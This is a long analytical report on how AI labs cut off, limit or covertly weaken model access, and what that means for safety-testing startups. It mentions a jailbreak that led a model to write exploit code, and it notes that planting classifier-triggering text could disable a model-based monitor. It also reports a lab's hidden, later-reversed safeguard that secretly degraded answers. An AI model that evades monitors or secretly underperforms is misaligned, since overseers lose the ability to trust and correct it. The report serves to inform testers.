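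OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the most their custom contract allowed. That contract gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of control, meaning that Cursor had come under new ownership. OpenAI's standard terms don't give it this right, and they let a customer transfer its contract to a company that buys its business, so on this point Cursor was worse off than a small startup that had accepted the standard terms.

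OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter had breached its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also argued that it was more accountable for how customers used its models now that the models were becoming more capable. It did not accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's team.

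The worry about distillation was reasonable, because a company that had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs now owned a product that received those outputs all day. But Musk and OpenAI were also enemies. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026), and the suit had failed in May. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

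OpenAI's existing models stayed available in Cursor during the notice period, but OpenAI refused to supply new ones, starting with Astra, its next model. Losing access to new models can hurt a coding tool well before the shutoff date, because many developers want the latest model and can easily try another editor.

OpenAI published instructions for developers who wanted to keep using its models in Cursor. They could enter their own OpenAI keys or connect through an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Both options worked only for chat and for agents running on the developer's own computer, not for autocomplete, automatic choice of model, agents running in the cloud, scheduled tasks or Cursor's command-line tool. Developers also had to pay OpenAI for each token on top of their Cursor subscription.

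As another option, OpenAI suggested installing its own coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor. Codex competes with Cursor's agent, so some of the customers OpenAI was helping through the transition might well have become Codex users.

Cursor probably had less to lose than this suggests. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its model traffic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026). Truell had a motive to play down the damage, but Cursor had other models to sell, including Claude, its own models and Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

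Truell still objected, writing that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business, according to Gear Live (2026). Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI extended its November 12 deadline for cutting Cursor off. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said technical progress by both companies' teams had made the agreement possible. It also said the agreement adds stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but didn't explain what those protections are.

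SpaceX still owns the editor, so its ownership was evidently not an absolute obstacle for OpenAI. OpenAI got stronger protections without switching off the existing models, which suggests that it gained much from the threat alone. SpaceX could offer OpenAI access to the many developers who use the editor, while a small testing company would have much less to bargain with.

### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

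Sometimes a government makes the decision to cut off access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was given only to approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

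The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Such a check is especially difficult with API customers. Anthropic usually can't tell which of a startup's users or employees sent a request, and the startup may not know that person's nationality. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need their own controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model.

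The government cited national security, but its letter gave Anthropic no details. The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

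Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

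Many security professionals agreed with it, though. Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. In their view, the jailbreak had only allowed secure code review, which defenders do all the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter soon had more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

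Some of these companies had lost a tool they were using. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that organisations with Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). She added that a ban by nationality could divide security teams, because many rely on staff who aren't US citizens. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, saw no clear need to restrict Mythos yet, but he thought restrictions might become necessary as models grew more capable of serious harm.

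Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to another lab's. If Anthropic's tests were right, they could have used those models to reproduce everything in the Amazon report. But switching wouldn't have been enough for a company whose product depended on abilities that only the new models had, or for a tester that a client had hired to examine Fable 5.

The order came during a wider dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Security may not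 have been the government's only motive, though this history doesn't show that the concern was insincere.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for Anthropic's direct customers worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer, so a startup that had chosen a cloud company to protect itself from Anthropic would have been worse off in this case.

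The restored Fable 5 was also slightly less useful. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A security startup whose product reads a lot of code would probably notice the difference.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria include how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. If governments adopted such a scale,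 they might be less likely to shut down a model over a minor finding.

The episode matters to red-teaming companies because it began with a test report. A startup that finds a similar weakness now has to consider that reporting it could lead to the withdrawal of a model it and its clients use. Amazon is big enough to withstand that, but a small testing company might lose its main line of work for weeks.

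Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Until such a process exists, labs and their customers cannot reliably predict what would trigger another order.

### Chinese ownership and subscription tools

Anthropic has also restricted whole groups of customers through general rules. It had already refused to sell to companies in China and some other countries when, in September 2025, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that these owners could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

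Under this rule, a safety startup in Singapore could lose access to Claude by selling 60% of its shares to a company in Beijing, even if its staff, product and customers stayed the same. The rule is clearer than the competing-use clause because a startup can work out in advance whether a sale would exceed the ownership limit.

In 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use ordinary Claude subscriptions to run outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, but an agent that works all day can use far more tokens than a person typing questions, so a heavy user could cost Anthropic much more than they paid. The investor Rory O'Driscoll made this argument on SaaStr, saying that a company with more demand than it can serve will stop subsidising its heaviest users.

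These users could keep their tools if they paid for their usage separately, so the tools lost cheap tokens but kept access to Claude. Because Anthropic still includes Claude Code in its subscriptions, the restriction made outside tools more expensive to run than Anthropic's own, even if Anthropic only meant to control its costs.

### What decided each case

| Customer or model | Main ground | Notice | Outcome |
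|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI, and scarce computing power | Less than five days | Direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 about six weeks later, under a different buyer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Alleged use of Claude to build competing products | None reported | Anthropic promised access for benchmarking and safety tests, but it is unclear whether OpenAI got it |
| Cursor, 2026 | Sale to SpaceX, and past breaches by Musk's companies | 76 days, then an extension | New agreement before any shutoff |
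| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government order | None | Fable 5 back after 19 days |

Of the customers in the table, only OpenAI lost access because of its own conduct. Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of who might soon own it. In Cursor's case, OpenAI cited misconduct by other companies belonging to Cursor's new owner. In June 2026 the government made the decision, and it had no complaint against any of the customers who lost access.

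A startup can avoid training models that a lab forbids, but it has little control over press reports that the lab's rival wants to buy it. Promptfoo, a testing company that belongs to OpenAI, could face a problem like Windsurf's, because Anthropic could decide that selling Claude to it would be just as odd.

Labs haven't been consistent about who owns their customers, though. In 2025 Anthropic didn't want to supply a coding tool that OpenAI might buy, but a year later it offered more computing power to Cursor, which already belonged to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Anthropic may have seen a chance to take business from OpenAI, or it may have had more capacity to sell. Either way, Cursor's case shows that rivalry between labs can protect a customer that can switch.

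No lab appears to have publicly singled out a safety startup for a cutoff. Safety startups that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access in June 2026, but so did everyone else, so the loss isn't evidence of retaliation or of an attempt to remove a competitor.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no testing company has lost access. Windsurf and Cursor had many users who would notice a missing model, while a small testing company might have a dozen clients. It might also keep quiet because it hopes to get its access back, or because its contract restricts what it can say about the lab.

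## Models that withhold help from some uses and some customers

A lab can also limit a customer without closing the customer's account. Each request is screened by a classifier, a separate model that recognises certain subjects. When the classifier flags a request, the lab can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model (known as fallback) or have the same model give a worse answer. The customer's other requests go through as usual.

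Safety startups are more likely than most customers to run into these limits because their work involves malware, jailbreaks and questions about dangerous abilities. A testing company also has to know which model produced each answer, or it may publish results about the wrong model.

### Refusals and fallback

Classifiers on several recent Claude models decline requests that seem to involve cyberattacks, dangerous biology, building competing AI models, extracting the model's internal reasoning, or some other uses that Anthropic's policy restricts. An API customer then receives a refusal that usually names the category, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The customer can turn on a feature that retries declined requests on another Claude model. Anthropic's own apps do this by default and notify the user.

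A refusal arrives as an ordinary successful response, so software that checks only for errors can mistake it for an empty answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a startup sells a monitor that uses Fable to judge a coding agent's actions, exploit code in the agent's log may be enough to trigger a refusal. The monitor then has no verdict, so the startup must have decided in advance whether to block the action or let it through. If it lets such actions through, an attacker could disable the monitor by planting text that the classifier is likely to flag.

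A monitor might also ask the model to put its reasoning in a separate field, so that a person can check why the monitor blocked something. Anthropic lists such fields as a common cause of refusals for reasoning extraction and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Falling back to a weaker model hurts a customer's results more on hard work than on easy work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives scores for Fable 5 and for Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that initially took over requests flagged by a classifier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Fable 5 solved 95% and Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. On the harder of two sets of tasks in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark made by Cognition, Fable 5 passed 30.2% and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%. A startup that chose Fable 5 for its most difficult work could therefore lose about half its successes on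 flagged requests.

Some of those requests will be harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after Fable 5's release. Anthropic fixed that case by the next day. At launch, the company said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.1, released in September, produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

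Anthropic charges customers for the input when it refuses a request over biology, competing models or reasoning extraction, even if the model has written nothing. It says the charge discourages people from probing its safeguards at scale, and that it measures few false alarms in these categories. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a tester who sent 10,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each and received only refusals would pay $200. That is a small expense even for a startup, so the missing answers are a much bigger problem than the charge.

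### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic announced on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training across many machines, and AI chip design.

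When a classifier flagged cybersecurity or biology, users would see that Opus 4.8 had taken over. By contrast, the safeguard on AI development "will not be visible to the user", according to the original passage, reproduced by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (Willison (2026)). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer. Anthropic might alter the prompt before the model read it, or add steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. It might also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

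Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because companies that develop AI are likely to be heavy users.

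Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build models as risky as its own without equally strong protections. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A contract does little to stop a company willing to break it, so Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well.

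Neither reason explains why Anthropic hid the safeguard. Anthropic later said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner and with very few false alarms (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

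This argument has some merit, because an evader who sees a refusal knows to try another wording. But under the hidden version, a startup that Anthropic flagged wrongly would pay full price for worse answers and have no particular reason to complain, so Anthropic would hear about few of its errors. Nobody outside the company could easily have checked how rare those errors were.

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, made the customer's case in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He had trained his own models to search and rank the app's results, and he argued that many ordinary software companies now do this kind of work. If Claude gave him bad advice about this work, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had applied. His models were probably far too small for the safeguard to target, but he had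 no way to confirm this.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less capable without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But he asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier, and suspected Anthropic was partly protecting its market position.

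Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs hype AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball's point also matters to safety startups, because they need customers to believe that AI risks are real.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic's policy would not slow AI down. In his view, a lab that wants to slow progress and has the best model should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Others could then catch up, but nobody would advance the frontier. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, so he was testing whether Anthropic's policy fitted its stated aim.

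His rule works only if every new leader follows it. If only Anthropic followed it, a rival could use Claude to catch up and then pull ahead, and Anthropic would have helped the kind of company it was worried about. Anthropic had published an essay the week before saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company indicated that it would not pause alone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. That position is consistent with limiting rivals, but one would also expect it from a company that wanted to stay ahead.

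Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy late on June 10, a day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and the company apologised. Under the new policy, users of Anthropic's apps would see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card to match on June 11. Two days after the reversal, the US government's order forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 altogether.

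Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison welcomed it too, though he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic has kept the category, which on Fable 5 and 5.1 covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training, AI chip design and writing low-level software for certain unusual chips.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's documentation on refusals mentions Fable 5.1 but not 5.2. The limit on AI development probably still applies, because Anthropic kept it in Fable 5.1 and has not announced a change. A startup working on large-scale training should test whether the limit applies before relying on the new model.

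### What weakening does to a test score

A tester who measured Fable 5 under the original policy could have published a wrong figure without making any mistake. Suppose a benchmark contains some tasks on which the lab weakens the model. Let f be the share of such tasks, p₁ the model's success rate on the tasks it attempts at full strength, and p₂ its success rate on the weakened ones. The measured score is then

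(1 − f) × p₁ + f × p₂

If the weakened tasks are no harder than the others, the model would have scored p₁ on the whole benchmark without the safeguard. The safeguard therefore lowers the score by f × (p₁ − p₂).

A model that solves 80% of tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened would score 79.99% on a general benchmark where f, the share of tasks on which it is weakened, is 0.03%, the same as Anthropic's estimate for all traffic. No tester would notice the 0.01-point difference, and it is too small to matter.

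A benchmark of AI research is very different, because many of its tasks involve the work that the safeguard targets. If f is 60%, the model scores 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%, so the tester reports a figure 18 points below what the model can do. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the average settles at 62%.

The 62% figure is accurate for what customers get but not for the underlying model, which Anthropic's own staff can use without the safeguard and which a thief might steal. A client who wants to know whether AI could soon speed up its own development needs the figure for the underlying model. The hidden safeguard would have made the model look less capable in an area where underestimating it could be dangerous.

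The tester couldn't correct the figure, because they would have one measurement and three unknowns. They might reword the tasks to hide their purpose and see whether the score rose. But a lab could treat that as an attempt to evade its safeguards, and rewording can also change how hard a task is.

Weakened answers can also look like ordinary incompetence. According to the revised Anthropic system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would naturally attribute to the model itself.

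Visible fallback lets a tester count the affected tasks. Anthropic has published results that show its effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 coding tasks. In Fable 5's run, a safeguard triggered in 20.9% of trials and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

Putting the two models' overall scores into the formula gives 0.791 × 88% + 0.209 × 82.7%, or 86.9%. Fable 5 scored 2.6 points lower. Chance may explain some of the gap, since there are only 89 tasks. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over work another model had begun. If Fable 5 succeeded in 88% of the trials without a fallback, it succeeded in only about 70% of the trials with one. A tester therefore can't assume that p₂ equals the weaker model's usual score.

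Classifiers can also trigger much more often during a test than in general use. Anthropic's triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall but in more than a fifth of these trials, even though Terminal-Bench tests coding rather than hacking.

How a tester handles refusals can change the result more than the safeguard does. Without automatic fallback, blocked trials produce no answer. If the tester counts them as failures and Fable 5 again solves 88% of the rest, its score drops to about 70%. If the tester leaves them out, the score is 88%, but it covers only the tasks that the classifier allowed. A careful report would give the share of blocked trials and say how the tester scored them.

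A tester who counts fallbacks by their markers can miss some. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the API can send later requests in it straight to that model for about an hour, and those answers don't contain the usual marker for a switch. To count them all, the tester has to check the name of the model that answered, which Anthropic includes in every response.

Some tests can't be run on the public model. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program without its source code and asks it to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, but it gave no separate result for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work. A startup would need access to Mythos 5 to check the reported result.

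### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

A lab can lift some of these limits for customers it has approved, which is called vetted or trusted access. Anthropic began doing this on a large scale in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release. The first members were cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. By June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

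When Mythos 5 came out in June, organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade for less than half the price. Anthropic said it would keep adding partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned a programme for cybersecurity organisations to apply more systematically, and another for biology researchers.

Admission has since become more open, though Anthropic decides who gets in. Organisations with beneficial uses in biomedical research or cybersecurity can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program. For Mythos 5.1, the company also described access for vetted individuals.

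A security startup could fit the cybersecurity programme well, since finding weaknesses before criminals do is a beneficial use. A startup that tests whether models deceive their users, or how well they can do AI research, has no obvious programme to apply to. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs from Fable mainly in its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Passing a cybersecurity review may therefore leave the limit on AI development in place.

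A startup has little recourse if a classifier keeps blocking legitimate work. Anthropic invites customers to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and uses the reports to improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reconsider individual cases. A customer doing defensive security work on Opus can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but the help page includes no way to appeal a rejection.

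OpenAI has its own trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity. A company that tests both labs' models can't rely on one lab's approval to get the same access from the other, so it may have to go through two reviews and could end up with unequal access. If it then compared the models, it would have to check that any differences in the results weren't due to the labs' safeguards.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its strongest models, the Mythos class that includes Fable 5, for 30 days, even when customers buy through a cloud company. This helps it spot attacks that span many requests. Anthropic says it won't train new models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, and it logs every time an employee looks at it. Some security firms may still find this condition hard to accept. A red-teaming startup may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their data,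 and if it tests Fable, Anthropic keeps a copy of every attack for a month.

### Protection against misuse, or protection for incumbents

Anthropic has a strong case for limiting help with cyberattacks. The same request can come from a defender or a criminal, and the model can't identify the sender. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in tests of exploit development, and Anthropic says it is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The Financial Times has reported that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. If so, criminals would probably find it useful too.

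The safeguards also seem to work fairly well. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody was trying to get around them. In more than 1,000 hours, a separate bug bounty (which pays people for finding flaws) produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Amazon's researchers soon found the narrower technique that led to the government's order.

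The evidence on biology is thinner but still worrying. Anthropic asked six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, to use Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace rare expertise.

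The security executives who signed June's open letter did not think Mythos was uniquely good at hacking. If attackers can get similar help from another model, the limits mostly inconvenience defenders. This objection is strongest for simple vulnerabilities like those in the Amazon report, and weaker for difficult exploits, where Mythos had a large lead over Anthropic's other models.

The charge that limits favour incumbents is more serious when the lab sells its own product. Anthropic's Claude Security scans customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. In September it ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to approved customers, and Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for cybersecurity work. A startup selling a rival scanner might therefore have had to build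 it on Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's scanner used the less restricted model.

Two facts make this less unfair than it sounds. Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the startup could still build a scanner. It would be at a disadvantage mainly if its product also had to write exploits to prove the flaws were real. Claude Security is also harder to misuse than the model behind it, because it returns findings and patches and doesn't carry out whatever task a user types, so Anthropic had a safety reason to offer it more widely than the model.

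Even so, Anthropic now decides whether companies that compete with Claude Security may use Mythos. It could reject a rival for good security reasons or for commercial ones, and the rival might not be able to tell which. Small firms are likely to have the most trouble getting access, since a large bank or software company can more easily show a reviewer that it is trustworthy.

The limit on AI development is the hardest to defend as a safety measure, because Anthropic also has a business interest in withholding help from rivals. It could have refused to help competitors without giving a safety argument, but it gave one, and it uses its own models to speed up the same kind of research. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

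That estimate covers everything AI does for Anthropic's researchers, so it overstates how much the blocked requests alone would help a rival. Blocked customers can also use Opus or another lab's model. The limit probably does little to slow OpenAI or Google, which can write training code with their own strong models. It is a bigger obstacle for a new company trying to build its first frontier model.

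Most safety startups aren't trying to do that, and training a small harm filter should fall outside the limit. Companies that test whether a model can do AI research are the most exposed, because they have to ask for the work that Anthropic blocks. For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic has accepted that whether a model should help depends on who is asking. It could do the same for AI research by letting approved testers evaluate the model without the safeguard.

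## Rate limits, price changes and model retirement

A lab can make a startup's product slower, more expensive or unusable even if the startup keeps its account and follows every rule. The lab decides how many tokens the startup can use per minute, what they cost and when to retire each model. These limits, prices and retirement dates usually apply to every customer on the same terms, so a lab can't easily use them to target one company. They affect testers most, because testers need many answers from a model that stays the same throughout a test.

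### How rate limits work

If a customer exceeds its limit on requests or tokens per minute, the API rejects further requests until some of the allowance returns. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three main tiers, Start, Build and Scale, and Anthropic assigns customers to them based on their usage history and "account standing". New customers may begin on a lower Evaluation tier, which Anthropic uses to prevent fraud. OpenAI also has three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and moves customers up automatically as they buy more credit. The software company Respan puts the threshold for OpenAI's top tier at $500.

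If an evaluation has 500 tasks and the tester runs each one 20 times, because a model's answers vary, that makes 10,000 attempts. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, the evaluation uses 2 billion tokens. Anthropic's Start-tier limit on input to Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 million tokens a minute, and at that rate the evaluation would take about 17 hours. A new account with a tenth of that limit would need about seven days.

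Anthropic sets lower limits for Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. The table compares them with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, treating all 2 billion tokens as new input.

| Model and tier | Tokens per minute | Time for 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 500,000 | 67 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Build | 1,500,000 | 22 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 4,000,000 | 8 hours |
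| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 1,000,000 | 33 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 4,000,000 | 8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 40,000,000 | 50 minutes |

The last figure is too optimistic, because both labs also restrict how fast a customer's traffic can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A tester who followed that advice would finish in about two hours and 40 minutes.

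Anthropic's rate limits exclude most tokens read from a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed. An agent rereads its history at every step, so much of its input can come from the cache. If 80% of it did, the evaluation on Fable 5.2's Start tier would take about 13 hours instead of 67.

Small customers also have much higher rate limits than they used to. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, according to Willison (2025), *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. At the old limit, the same evaluation would have taken 46 days.

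Anthropic's monthly spending caps are now a bigger obstacle than its per-minute limits. Customers can spend up to $500 a month on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. At $10 per million input tokens, the price of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5 at launch, the evaluation would cost $20,000. A Start customer would reach the cap after 250 of the 10,000 attempts and then lose access until the next month, unless Anthropic moved it to a higher tier. Even if caching cut the bill to a quarter, the remaining $5,000 would be far above the Build cap. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each customer.

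A startup can ask for higher limits, but the lab has to decide how far to trust it. Anthropic's contract requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Red-teaming traffic looks a lot like abuse, so a testing company may have to explain its use more than a company that summarises documents. At OpenAI, reaching a higher tier doesn't guarantee access to every model, since some models have their own requirements.

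Opening several accounts to get around rate limits is risky, because OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from circumventing them. Buying through a cloud company may not help either. Amazon sells access to a version of Claude's platform on which Anthropic sets the rate limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

### When the model changes during a test

The longer a test takes, the more likely the lab is to change the model before the test ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat it as out of date once those conditions change.

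If an update halfway through the evaluation raised the model's success rate from 40% to 50%, the tester would report 45%, which is wrong for both versions. The tester could watch for such changes by repeating the same 200 attempts every day, at 2% of the cost of the full evaluation. But each day's score would vary by about 3.5 points by chance, so the check would barely detect a ten-point change.

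Labs reduce this problem by selling snapshots, fixed versions of a model that customers can request by name. One GPT-5 snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", has its date in its name. OpenAI lists only one snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, and its name has no date. If OpenAI changed the model behind that name, a tester couldn't tell from the name.

A lab can also replace one model with another. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite starting on December 1, 2026, and to charge the newer model's price, according to a Japanese list of retirement dates, oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*. Most customers' software would keep running, but a tester who missed the notice could publish results for the wrong model. Anthropic's API returns an error when a customer requests a retired model, which breaks products but doesn't mislead testers. Testers could at least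 look up Google's change, but they could not have detected the hidden weakening that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5.

Testers can lose settings as well as models. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and testers often set it low to make results easier to repeat. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Its newer models had already accepted only the default values, so testers can't run them at the low temperatures they used on older ones.

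### How much notice labs give before retiring a model

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stop working on November 30. It also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. For example, Fable 5.2 should stay available until at least November 9, 2027, though Anthropic calls these dates tentative.

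OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it.

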